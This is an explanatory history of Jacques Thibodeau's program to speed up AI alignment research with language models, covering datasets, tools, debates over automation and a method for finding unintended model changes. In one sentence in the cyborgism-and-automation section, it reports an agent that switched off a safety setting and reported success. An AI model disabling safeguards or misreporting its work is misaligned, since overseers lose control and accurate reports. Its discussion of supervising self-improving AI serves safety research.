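# Jacques Thibodeau's program to speed up AI alignment research with language models

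## What was the program for, and how did it differ from cyborgism and from automating alignment research?

Accelerating Alignment, a program that began in 2022, aimed to speed up AI alignment research with language models. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people who supervise them. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it write, summarize and answer questions. When the work began, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3.

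The program grew out of a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time scheme in which volunteers agree on a research proposal and work on it together for some months, mostly online. Jacques Thibodeau, a member of the team, was a former data scientist with a background in physics who had moved into AI safety at the start of that year. He named the program and continued it after the camp. Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith, Thibodeau, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds wrote the 2022 paper on the team's collection of alignment texts. Quintin Pope and Owen Dudney worked with Thibodeau on a companion agenda about AI systems that improve AI systems, but neither is credited with the research tools in the program's own posts.

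In March 2022 the team surveyed researchers about the tools they wanted. It presented its dataset in June and reported the survey results in December. In April 2023 Thibodeau and his partners published the companion agenda on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as jacquesthibs. That year he also sought grants for an "Alignment Research Assistant", a suite of language-model tools, and in July 2024 he helped run a related hackathon. In early 2025 he joined the machine-learning engineer Ronak Mehta in what became Coordinal Research, a small organization for automating safety research. The two parted in October 2025, and Mehta wound Coordinal down in 2026.

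### Ready before the stronger model

The team built research tools on a model as limited as GPT-3 because it wanted to find out what was useful while the models were still weak, so that it could produce very good alignment work as soon as "GPT-(N-1)" came out. The name plays on OpenAI's numbering. The team didn't define N, but it also wrote of "pre-AGI" models (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work), so GPT-N probably meant the first model capable enough to be dangerous. GPT-(N-1) would then be the last model before it, strong enough to help a great deal and still reasonably safe to use. The team hoped that for the first six months after that model's release, such tools would disproportionately help alignment work. It wanted to have interfaces, a data pipeline and engineers ready to start as soon as the model came out.

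The argument is roughly that the period in which a model is both very helpful and not yet dangerous may be short, and that people working to make AI more capable will use the model from the first day. Writing software, gathering data and changing how researchers work all take months, so anyone who waits for the model before starting will lose a good part of that period.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about months. If a new model needs little preparation, because it follows plain instructions and its maker ships good tools with it, an early start gains much less. The argument nevertheless lasted as long as the program did. In its 2025 funding pitch, Coordinal Research quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected delays in bringing AI into safety work. Coordinal conceded that nobody can time an exponential perfectly, but preferred being too early to being too late.

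The team also thought that most researchers, including those in alignment, underrated GPT-3. People who dismissed the model had often spent very little time with it or had given it poor prompts (the text that a model receives and continues). The team believed that with better prompts, a person could draw out abilities that were in some respects superhuman, and might begin to see how such a model could automate alignment research. Its evidence was its own experience of using language models for writing and brainstorming, which it called fruitful. That experience was a fair reason to build a prototype, but weak evidence of how much faster anyone's research would go.

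In his 2023 grant proposal, Thibodeau aimed to raise productivity in alignment research by a factor of 10 to 100 during "crunch time", by which he meant the year before AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten human survival. The proposal's public summary does not explain how he reached this figure or how the gain would be measured, so the figure is best taken as a statement of ambition. The assistant was also meant to help newcomers get up to speed.

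### Tools for a researcher who does the thinking

The program's closest predecessor was Elicit, a research assistant from the organization Ought that uses language models to help people find and digest papers. The 2022 team described its project as similar in motivation, but with more emphasis on keeping a person in the loop and with alignment researchers as its only audience. The team limited the audience to avoid speeding up the work of people who build more capable AI.

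The program's first ideas were modest: a model that summarizes existing alignment research, one that expands an outline into a draft post, and a brainstorming aid that offers counterexamples and counterarguments. In each case the researcher decides what to work on and judges the output. This is augmentation, in which AI makes researchers faster or better while they still do the main thinking.

The bolder long-run list included a superhuman personal assistant and an "oracle", an AI that answers whatever questions people ask it. If a researcher asks an oracle how to align an AI and gets a good answer, the researcher has done little of the thinking. The 2022 plan therefore contained two different ideas about the human's role, and other people soon argued over which was safe.

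### Cyborgism

In *Cyborgism*, a post from early 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous writer janus proposed closely combining a human researcher with a language model, with the human doing all the steering. They credited the word "cyborgism" to Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture and thanked Thibodeau, among others, for comments on drafts.

Dupuis and janus start their case with how base models work. These language models have learned only to predict text and have had no further training to follow instructions. A base model works out which words are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can continue a text in almost any voice without pursuing an aim of its own. Dupuis and janus call such a model a simulator and contrast it with an agent, which has goals and selects actions to reach them.

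Simulators of that period were poor substitutes for human researchers. Dupuis and janus list four weaknesses: a simulator does not work toward a goal, loses track in a long document, has little grasp of the actual situation, and produces wildly varying output. They object to fixing these weaknesses to make an autonomous research assistant, because the same fixes would help build a powerful autonomous agent, the kind of system that alignment researchers fear.

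The repairs would not leave much time to use the assistant either. Until they are complete, it is good only for narrow tasks, and once they are complete, a dangerous agent is probably close. Dupuis and janus add that the usual repair method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), spoils the model for their purposes. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model favor the kind they rate highly. Dupuis and janus think this narrows the range of thought a user can get from the model and filters the model's knowledge through preferences that nobody can inspect. They extend the argument to oracles, because a good oracle also has to stay on task, reason in many steps and keep to the facts.

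Cyborgism recommends making use of language models' weaknesses. A model that wanders can follow any line of thought, and one that keeps little context can approach a problem afresh, which people find hard. Highly varied output is a nuisance in a mass-market product but helps someone who will read twenty attempts and keep the best. The main example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface that displays generated text as a branching tree. The user reads several continuations, cuts those that go wrong, returns to an earlier point and grows new branches from there. The user supplies the purpose at every fork and, with practice, learns to predict what the model will do.

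This requires more of the user than a summarizer does. A researcher can only accept or reject a summarizer's finished output, but janus wanted the researcher involved while the ideas were being produced, when mistakes are easier to notice.

Dupuis and janus acknowledged that much of their evidence was anecdotal and that usefulness and agency tend to rise together. They used a missile as an example. Better fins and sights make it more accurate up to a point, but the large gain comes from an onboard computer that steers it toward the target. People might also be tempted to use records of how skilled users steer a model to train a model to steer itself. Readers of the post doubted that the human is the only one steering, and one thought some of janus's replies had contradicted the strongest version of that claim. It seems to me that the model does some of the steering, because the person chooses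 among branches that the model wrote.

Dupuis then led a cyborgism team at the 2023 camp. According to AI Safety Camp's summaries (2023), the team built Scaffold, an app based on an earlier tool by Gabe Mukobi, which simulated the Alignment Forum to show users what comments a planned post might attract. They also made Cyberduck, an add-on for the note-taking program Obsidian that asked the writer questions and searched the alignment dataset for relevant passages. An experiment in writing with heavy use of a model produced two posts, including *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to cyborgism. The team reported new ideas and a better feel for how language models behave. Its summary, most of which GPT-4 wrote, includes no measure of whether anyone's alignment research improved.

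### Handing the research to the machine

Dupuis and janus were arguing chiefly against OpenAI, which in 2022 had published a plan for language models to take over more and more of the intellectual work of alignment while people mostly supervised. The idea predated the plan, and Thibodeau understood it to be a significant part of the agenda of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, and a source of Christiano's optimism. Jan Leike was its chief advocate at OpenAI. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever became co-leaders of a new "Superalignment" team, which aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

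Leike explained the plan to Filan in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, make sure it could be trusted, and set it to work on the harder problem. He imagined AI taking over one type of task after another, rather than replacing employees one by one, while people concentrated on whatever remained. He thought a really large increase in output would require automating 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks.

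Leike sorted those tasks into two groups. The first is ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing and running experiments, which he expected the whole field to automate anyway. The second is deciding which experiments would advance alignment, and he wanted his team to focus on this group.

Leike answered the worry about capabilities by arguing that far more people work on making AI more capable than on aligning it, so if both groups receive the same help, the smaller one gains more. He also thought the system would not need long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks with clear limits, such as suggesting next steps after a paper, and combine the results. Even if this made the system less capable, he thought that would be tolerable, because an automated alignment researcher does not have to compete in a market.

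Filan was not fully persuaded, because deciding what to do next seems to require a view of the whole problem, which small, self-contained tasks don't easily allow. Leike replied that the prompt could include the wider goals and people could judge each proposed direction as it came. Filan also asked what would be left for the automated researcher to solve if building one already requires people to align a smart, creative system. Leike answered that people would align a system of about their own level, that system would work out how to align the next, and so on. He regarded it as an empirical question whether a useful automated researcher would arrive before a dangerous one. Dupuis and janus had assumed that the two would arrive almost together, and this difference explains much of the disagreement.

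### One umbrella for both

From 2022 on, Thibodeau's Accelerating Alignment program covered both augmenting researchers and having AI generate alignment research. This breadth makes sense given the timing argument, since a clean dataset and a working interface are useful preparation whether the next model is a good assistant or a good researcher.

It also makes sense given the size of the target. If AI takes over a share *p* of the hours a piece of research needs, without using any human time, and the rest goes no faster than before, the work speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). For a researcher who spends a fifth of the week reading, a perfect summarizer that replaced all of that reading would speed up the work by a factor of only 1.25. A factor of 10 requires AI to take over 90 percent of the hours, and a factor of 100 requires 99 percent, which is where Leike's figures begin. Tools that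 leave the main thinking to a person are unlikely to produce speedups that large by saving time alone.

In his notes for the 2024 hackathon, Jacques Thibodeau wrote that efficient work on the wrong project is worth nothing, so help in choosing what to work on could matter more than speed. He also asked how AI agents might automate parts of alignment research.

The program's emphasis shifted toward automation over time. By 2025, in *Assuring Trustworthy Reasoning of Automated AI Safety Research*, Thibodeau described automation as a core part of the strategy for reaching superintelligence safely and cited Leike, who had by then moved to Anthropic. Coordinal's pitch still promised tools for human researchers, along with a system that would take a research plan, run the experiments and write the report. The companion agenda covers how to keep automated AI research safe and under control. Dupuis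 and janus wanted to avoid building autonomous researchers, whereas Thibodeau expected them to be built and wanted them to help with safety work early.

Researchers still disagree about this choice. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that AI that does research with people will reach superintelligence faster and more safely than AI that improves itself alone. Theirs is a position paper and includes no experiment comparing the two approaches. They welcome the acceleration that Dupuis and janus feared. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* (2026) examines how a person can follow and redirect many agents at once when those agents already carry out research. Its author once found, deep in a long transcript, that an agent asked to subvert a safety setting had simply switched the setting off and reported success.

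## What did the 2022 team build, and what did researchers say they needed?

The team's main product was the Alignment Research Dataset, a large collection of writing about alignment in a form that programs can use. The team also analyzed part of the collection, built a few prototypes that used it, and asked researchers how they do their work.

### Gathering the field's writing

Alignment researchers want to exchange ideas quickly, so they publish in many places. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding AI alignment research* that much of the work appears on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site. Some of it appears on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before formal publication, and the rest is spread over blogs, recorded talks, half-public drafts and chat messages. Newcomers struggle to navigate these sources. Earlier catalogs left out some of them,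 fell out of date or gave no easy access to the text, which anyone building a search engine or summarizer would need.

The dataset includes 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers on alignment. The team added 1,326 blog articles, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 other reports and 23 books, which it supplied only on request. The collection contains about 53.6 million words. That total seems to include material the team gathered mainly for comparison, such as more than 28,000 posts from LessWrong, which covers many subjects besides AI.

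The team collected most of the text with programs that downloaded the forum posts and blogs and converted e-books and PDF files to plain text. For talks without a transcript, it used a speech-to-text service, then paid contractors to correct the results. It chose the arXiv papers by hand, starting from a 2020 bibliography and adding papers from two other lists, a newsletter and its own reading. It was strict at this stage because it wanted very few irrelevant papers.

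### A map in five parts

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to find the field's main branches from the text alone. They used only the Alignment Forum posts and the arXiv papers, the two largest sources that did not overlap.

They first gave each article's title and abstract to SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. SPECTER turns a text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and articles on related subjects get similar vectors. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They left out authors' names.

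To plot the 768-dimensional vectors on a flat map, the team used a method called UMAP, which gives each article two coordinates and is designed to keep articles with similar vectors close together. The team set it to consider 250 neighbors for each article. Other settings produced similar maps, but the map became unstable below about 40 neighbors.

To divide the articles into groups, the team applied k-means to the SPECTER vectors. The method starts with *k* center points and assigns each article to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of its articles and repeats both steps until little changes. In this way it tries to minimize

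Σⱼ Σ_{i in group j} ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²,

where xᵢ is the vector of article *i* and μⱼ is the center of group *j*. Adding groups will generally shrink this sum, so the team plotted it against *k* and settled on five, about where further groups brought little improvement. It acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective.

The team named the groups afterward, by skimming articles and checking who had written most of them.

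| Group | Articles | Subject | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | AI systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reward | S. Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork | S. Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | J. Steinhardt (20) |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | D. Kokotajlo (21) |
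| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people prefer and keeping AI from acting against it | S. Armstrong (54) |

The sizes add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 posts and papers in the team's list of sources, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The alignment foundations group contained most of the field's early, influential work, but on the map it lay apart from the applied work on agents and tools. Output per researcher was also more unequal there than in any other group. The team concluded that foundational research was critically important but insular and driven by comparatively few people.

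The authorship counts support the claim that few people work on alignment foundations. The five most prolific authors in that area have 444 credits between them, equal to 45 percent of its articles, while the top five in tool alignment have 75, or 13 percent. (Joint articles count more than once, so the true shares may be lower.) The evidence for isolation is weaker. Most foundational work appeared on the Alignment Forum and most work on agents and tools on arXiv, and the team warned that differences in format between the two sites affect the vectors. Some of the gap on the map could therefore come from how people write on each site. The arXiv papers that the team added later filled part of the space between foundations and agent alignment.

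The team admitted two other biases. Researchers don't publish on some important topics because they think the information is dangerous, so any collection of published text leaves those topics out. Counting articles also favors questions that are easy to write about. Separately, two articles can use similar words but take quite different approaches.

### A filter for new papers

The team noticed that its count of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. It suspected it had missed recent papers, so it trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to find them.

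The classifier used logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers in a paper's vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

During training, a program adjusts the weights so that alignment papers score high and other papers score low. The team used its 707 hand-picked papers as the alignment examples. The other examples were 1,679 papers that those 707 cited but that were not in the alignment collection. The team trained the classifier on 80 percent of the papers and kept 20 percent for testing.

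On the test papers, the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. If one alignment paper and one other paper were picked at random, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. Kirchner and colleagues called the performance good, but "fair" seems closer. The test was hard because papers that alignment researchers cite often deal with nearby subjects. The classifier did better on an easier test, reliably rejecting 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

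The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75 percent. It chose this cutoff by looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored and by skimming papers; the match with the AUC is a coincidence.

A hypothetical new paper describes a robot that asks a person for help when it is unsure what the person wants. SPECTER converts the title and abstract into 768 numbers, and their weighted total is 1.5. The formula gives a score of 82 percent, so the paper enters the dataset. If the abstract had focused on faster robot training, and the paper had not mentioned human wishes until the fourth page, the total might be 0.4 and the score 60 percent. The filter would then exclude the same research, because it uses only the title and abstract.

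The filter can also let in papers that aren't about alignment. About 30 percent of the papers used to build the classifier were about alignment, and the scores reflect that mix. If only 5 percent of the papers in arXiv's AI section are about alignment, a paper that scores exactly 75 percent has roughly a 27 percent chance of being one of them. The true chance may be higher, since ordinary AI papers are probably easier to rule out than papers that alignment researchers cite. Still, the filter added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number the team had picked by hand, and the team did not report how many of them were about alignment. With these papers included, alignment research on arXiv appeared to grow as fast as on the forum, but that finding depends on the filter's accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues concluded only that automatic filtering "might be feasible", and it probably was as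 a first pass before a person checks the results.

### What researchers said they needed

The team opened its survey to established and prospective researchers on March 22, 2022, in *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*. Twenty-two people responded, and they could skip questions. The team also interviewed a few people. To save time, Thibodeau used GPT-3 to pull the key points from the open answers. The team published the results on December 19.

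Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, but the balance depended on the type of work. Conceptual researchers, who work mainly on theories and arguments, read forum posts and papers, took notes, connected ideas and wrote posts. One spent 45 percent of the time writing and editing, and worked out many of the ideas while doing so. Another spent 20 percent staring into space and letting ideas come.

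Coding and debugging took by far the most time for people who programmed experiments or worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One person put it at 70 to 75 percent of their interpretability work. By the formula in the previous section, a tool that did all of that coding would have made this person's work 3.3 to 4 times as fast. A tool that did all the reading would help far less, since one conceptual researcher reported spending only about 10 percent of their time on it. The largest time savings were therefore in ordinary programming, where companies were already selling help. The team noted that some of the tools people asked for, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, were "happening by default".

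However, researchers did not always spend the most time on the work they found most valuable. When the team asked where insights came from, the most common answer was talking to other people, followed by reading, writing and thinking. Some said the insight came after a conversation, while they were thinking it over. One respondent spent less than 2 percent of their time discussing ideas but called it the most valuable part of the work, and said they lacked the network to do more. Another spent half their time programming and 15 percent developing ideas, and thought the ideas probably mattered most. The team concluded from answers like these that tools should help researchers talk to each other, or to an AI that could play a similar role.

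Researchers described various bottlenecks. Some had too many papers to read and trouble finding the relevant ones. Some found it slow to write, code up ideas and turn them into working experiments. Others struggled to choose a problem, put an intuition into mathematics or tell whether an idea was worth sharing. One had more ideas than they could organize and kept some on paper for security, so they couldn't search those by keyword.

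Respondents also rated whether each of several possible tools would make them more productive if it worked. Many strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favorite alignment researchers that gave feedback on their writing. Respondents also wanted summaries of research. They were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum with posts and comments written by GPT. These preferences fit their other answers, since they already had too much to read and too little feedback.

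Their own suggestions included a better search engine and recommender for alignment research, a chatbot that answers questions about a given paper, and a tool that rewrites one section of a draft based on the text before and after it. One wanted a tool specializing in mathematics that would turn intuitions into formal statements and try to prove them. In the interviews, people asked for answers that cite their sources and for a way to see what a new paper adds to those they had already read. Another idea, which went well beyond assistance, was a system that would build experimental interfaces, test them on people and write a report, as a graduate student might.

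This survey can't show how common these wishes were. The respondents chose to answer a post about language-model tools, so they were probably keener on such tools than most researchers, and about half of them published mainly on the Alignment Forum. Even with a random sample of 22, the margin of error on an evenly split question would be about 21 percentage points either way. Small groups are better for discovering needs, because a random group of 22 has about a 90 percent chance of including someone with a problem that one researcher in ten has. GPT-3 may have dropped or merged answers, which adds some doubt about the summaries, although the team published many quotations and offered the answers to anyone who asked.

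Another weakness of the questions about tools is that people often misjudge whether they would use something that doesn't exist yet. The team expected to learn more by giving researchers prototypes to try. It also pointed out that researchers' current habits were probably far from the best, so a tool that fitted them perfectly might not be the most useful.

### From dataset to chatbot

By June 2022 the team had three early prototypes based on the dataset. One was an interactive version of the map that showed each article's title. The second was a summarizer, which the team made by training GPT-J, a freely available language model, further on the collection. A reader of the survey announcement who had considered something similar guessed that the summarizer would not work well even on blog posts. Kirchner and colleagues published no test of its quality.

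The third prototype was a search engine. A user pasted in the address of an Alignment Forum post, and the program compared the post's SPECTER vector with those of the other articles and listed the closest matches. An "Explain" button sent two abstracts to an OpenAI model, which described the articles' similarities and differences. The search engine came close to what some respondents wanted, because it could find related work that used different words for the same idea.

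*Introducing AlignmentSearch* (2023) describes a chatbot that three McGill University students, Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee, built on the dataset in response to a $5,000 bounty. Their program split the texts into passages of about 220 tokens (words or pieces of words) and computed a vector for each, for about $50 in total. When a user asked a question, the program found the passages with the most similar vectors, gave them to ChatGPT, and instructed it to answer from them and cite them. The students thought the answers were at least as good as those of the stronger GPT-4, but offered only their impressions as evidence.

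Stampy, a volunteer project that answers questions about AI safety on the site AISafety.info, built its own chatbot on the students' work and took over maintaining the dataset. The team shrank the collection to improve its quality and wrote software to fetch new articles regularly, according to its post *AI Safety Chatbot*. The chatbot can answer at three levels of difficulty and suggests follow-up questions with human-written answers. The team called it a very early prototype that could still get things wrong despite its citations. The project's page for the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* lists 14,271 entries, with selected LessWrong posts instead of nearly the whole forum.

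On June 18, 2024, Thibodeau wrote in *jacquesthibs's Quick takes* that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used the dataset and that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had used it for evaluations, which are tests of how a model behaves. He did not say what either company learned from it, and neither company has publicly confirmed his account.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of a more modest use. It took some of the labeled documents for testing a text filter from Stampy's version of the dataset. Its experiments also bear on whether anyone should train a model on such a collection. The researchers trained small language models from scratch and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. On one set of questions, models trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. The rate fell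 to 31 percent when the researchers removed most of the text about AI before training. The questions were simple and the models far less capable than the best ones, but the result gives some support to a warning on the dataset's page that its LessWrong posts dwell heavily on doom.

The dataset is also small for training. A commenter on *Beliefs and disagreements about automating alignment* put it at about 100 million tokens, with only a small part being clear and correct solutions, and doubted that a model could learn to do alignment research from it. By comparison, Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of general text in the main stage of training each of their small models. Size matters much less for search, because the language model can already write and needs only the right passages.

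By 2026 the public copy was out of date, according to a maintainer who said they were the main bottleneck to fixing it. By then, language models could also do much of the sorting. In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader describes how they started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude read and summarize those it confidently classified as AI safety papers. The database holds close to 4,000 papers. Because the method follows citations, it misses most blog and forum posts. To add them, the former trader began adapting the code behind the Alignment Research Dataset.

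## What was the research assistant meant to do, and what became of it?

Each of the 2022 team's prototypes did a single job. Thibodeau next planned to combine tools like these into one system, the Alignment Research Assistant, in which several language models would each manage part of the research process. In the 2023 grant summary he posted as jacquesthibs, he asked for a year's salary to work on the assistant and on the companion agenda about AI systems that improve AI systems. He hoped further money would pay for an engineer, partly so that he could divide his time among fewer tasks, and perhaps for an organization.

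### An assistant inside the code editor

The most detailed public plan is a list of tasks for volunteers that Thibodeau posted on July 5, 2024. He planned to put most of the assistant inside VS Code, a popular code editor, using Continue, an extension that connects the editor to language models. This suited the survey respondents who spent most of their time programming. Conceptual researchers would have had to work in a programmer's tool, although Thibodeau also wanted to connect the assistant to Google Docs and Obsidian.

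Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a language model to be friendlier also makes it agree with users' mistakes. She has a dozen papers open in her browser. One tool extracts their text in bulk and adds it to her project notes in the editor. She types a rough question, and an "autoprompt" feature expands it into a long, detailed prompt. The assistant searches her papers and the Alignment Research Dataset for relevant passages, then reports which models each experiment used, how the experimenters measured agreement and what they found. She can ask follow-up questions, and a sidebar explains unfamiliar terms.

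To run her own experiment, she inserts ready-made code from a shared library, including the tricky code for splitting the work across several processors. Meanwhile, another model periodically reviews the project and offers unsolicited suggestions. It might point out that the user is wrong in all her test questions, so a model that always disagreed would get a perfect score. She then adds questions in which the user is right. When she has a draft, a simulated reviewer objects that she tested only one model, so she repeats the experiment on a second.

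Much of the benefit would come from the shared record of the project. The reviewer and the suggestion model would already have the user's notes, code and sources, which she would have to paste into a separate chatbot.

Those two parts also look like the hardest to get right. Thibodeau proposed training or prompting the reviewer with data from OpenReview, a site where machine-learning conferences publish their reviews. Such reviews can teach a model what gets a paper accepted, which is different from whether the work helps to align AI. The survey respondents had wanted feedback like that of their favorite alignment researchers. Thibodeau also noted that too many suggestions would distract a researcher, and considered an option to hold them back until the end of a work session.

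Thibodeau kept the project private, recruited helpers and test users through a chat server, and gave himself two to three months to learn whether researchers found the tools useful. He doesn't appear to have published the testers' feedback or released a finished assistant.

### A weekend of tool building

From July 26 to 28, 2024, Thibodeau and Apart Research, a group that organizes AI safety hackathons, ran a hackathon on tools for alignment researchers, with $2,000 in prizes. EA Tech London and Safe AI London ran the London branch, the *Supercharging Alignment Hackathon*, which aimed to make AI safety research 5 or even 10 times as productive.

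Thibodeau wrote seven problem statements for the participants, some taken directly from researchers' complaints. Papers take a long time to read and often aren't worth it, so he asked for a tool that finds the few points valuable to a particular person and delivers them unprompted. Many researchers used language models less than they wanted to, because good prompts take time to write and the model lacks the project's background. He also asked for a way to connect the field's open questions with criticisms of them, which might later help AI agents propose ideas.

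Another problem was the time needed to turn a quick test into a full study. A researcher can try a simple idea in 24 hours, but repeating the test with other models, datasets and methods takes far longer. A tool that sped up this second phase would save a lot of time, and the researcher would still choose which ideas to test.

The statement on AI agents used the example of MAIA, a system that investigates the inner parts of an image-processing model. MAIA proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment, looks at the result and revises the hypothesis. That October, Thibodeau suggested building a version for language models and testing it first on simple cases where researchers already know the answer.

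Yonatan Cale, a reader of the announcement, guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, could do each of the suggested engineering projects from a single prompt. One such project was storing summaries so that a program needn't generate them twice. In October jacquesthibs agreed that a model should be able to do some of the projects quickly. If so, writing the software was already becoming the easy part, and the main difficulty was deciding what was worth showing to a researcher.

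### Supervising AIs improving AIs

Thibodeau's 2024 GitHub profile, under the name JayThibs, listed Accelerating Alignment beside the companion agenda, "Supervising AIs Improving AIs". Pope created this agenda. Dudney and Roman Engeler worked on it during MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Thibodeau helped write the April 2023 version.

The four considered two ways in which AI systems might improve themselves or their successors: better training methods, including new architectures (network designs), and better training data. They tentatively judged improving the data to be riskier, because a model gets most of its behavior from its data. A model with a new architecture trained on the same text would probably behave much like the old one. But a model that writes or selects its own training text can change its values as well as its knowledge, and its output is then used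 in the next round of training.

Small changes can then add up. If a bad habit appears in 1 percent of a model's answers and each round of self-training makes it 20 percent more common, it appears in about 6 percent after ten rounds. No single round looks alarming. The first, for example, raises the rate only from 1 to 1.2 percent. Thibodeau acknowledged that new architectures are more likely to bring sudden leaps in ability, so the ranking depends on whether drifting values are more dangerous than such leaps.

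To catch such drift, the group wanted a program that compares a model before and after training without researchers having to specify in advance what to look for. Researchers normally think of a behavior, write test questions for it and count the answers, which takes time and misses behaviors nobody thought of. The program would automate this part of alignment research, so the agenda overlaps here with the work on research tools.

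Three years later, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues presented a working version in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). Their program groups a large set of prompts by subject and has both models answer them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then receives the hypothesis and an answer to a new prompt, without being told which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of the original model.

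If the hypothesis describes a real difference, the two models' answers should get different scores. The program keeps only hypotheses that pass a statistical test, which it corrects for the number of hypotheses so that no more than about 5 percent of those it keeps should be flukes. Proposing and testing a hypothesis costs about nine cents, or $18 for the 200 the team generated for each changed model.

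Pope and colleagues first tried the method on differences they had planted. They instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, left the other alone, and repeated this for 36 personas with four runs each. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, even though the prompts concerned other personality traits. On average, 65 percent of the prompt groups led to a correct identification. The other hypotheses usually described a related but vaguer trait, yet they separated the two copies well, with an average AUC of 0.90. A hypothesis can therefore pass the test without identifying what changed, so an auditor should treat it as a lead to investigate.

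The team then examined three models that other methods had altered. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed, over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135 tested) | Prompts that may elicit stereotypes (50 tested) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
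| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The fact-editing case best shows why an open-ended search is useful. A standard test, which compares how likely each model is to answer "yes" or "no", showed almost no change. The new method showed that the edited model kept drifting toward the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception, which nobody had intended. The Harry Potter model gave slightly vaguer and less accurate answers about people and things in general.

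None of these experiments trained a model repeatedly on its own output, the situation that had worried the group in 2023. The reasoning experiment came closest, because an AI wrote the training text. The model learned to reason in steps, but it also rejected harm more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight, perhaps because the AI that wrote the text had learned those attitudes from human feedback. Training on AI-written text can evidently pass on values as well as skills. The method depends on the choice of prompts and can miss rare failures.

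Thibodeau took another part of the agenda to the 2024 AI Safety Camp. His project there, on "stable reflectivity", would test whether a model can recognize threats to its own values and wants to keep good ones. He planned about 300 labeled examples for each of five tasks:

- telling its own values from those of others;
- telling its present values from possible future ones;
- spotting events that could change values;
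- predicting what such an event would do;
- judging whether the change would be desirable.

In one example, criminals hack a financial chatbot, which then pursues only profit and recommends reckless investments. The model under test should treat this as outside interference that it must guard against. Such questions are a weak test because a model can learn the approved answer without holding the value. Thibodeau knew this and considered also measuring the model's internal workings.

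### From assistant to automated researcher

On October 1, 2024, Thibodeau began looking for co-founders for an organization that would help alignment researchers and gradually automate their work. He found Ronak Mehta through Catalyze Impact, a program that helps people start AI safety organizations. In April 2025 their organization, Coordinal Research, asked the public for money to develop two products.

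The first, Seed, was close to the old assistant. It would guide a researcher from a rough idea to a detailed project plan, link the plan to open questions in the field and produce starter code suited to AI coding agents, with the researcher taking part throughout. The second was a scaffold, the software around a language model that gives it tools and a sequence of steps. It would carry out a research plan, from background reading to report, and would need a person mainly at the beginning and the end.

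The founders had a demonstration of the scaffold and had collected more than 400 open questions for it to work on. A reasonably sized research target cost roughly $100, not counting GPUs, the specialized chips that many AI experiments need. At that price, one attempt at every question would have cost at least $40,000, and the founders had received their first $10,000.

The founders named four likely causes of failure. Current models might not be able to do research on their own, though the tools could still speed up literature reviews, coding and data analysis. Even a basic demonstration might need a lot of computing power. Researchers who had been disappointed by language models might not adopt the tools. And the system might help people make AI more capable, which the founders hoped to prevent by keeping the infrastructure private.

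Five days after announcing the first $10,000, Thibodeau reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, had rejected an application from Coordinal because it had applied as a for-profit. The founders had told the fund two weeks earlier that they were becoming a non-profit, but this came too late. A representative of the fund, calebp, replied that the for-profit status was probably not the only reason, though it had considerably raised the standard the application had to meet. He personally thought the project should probably be a for-profit.

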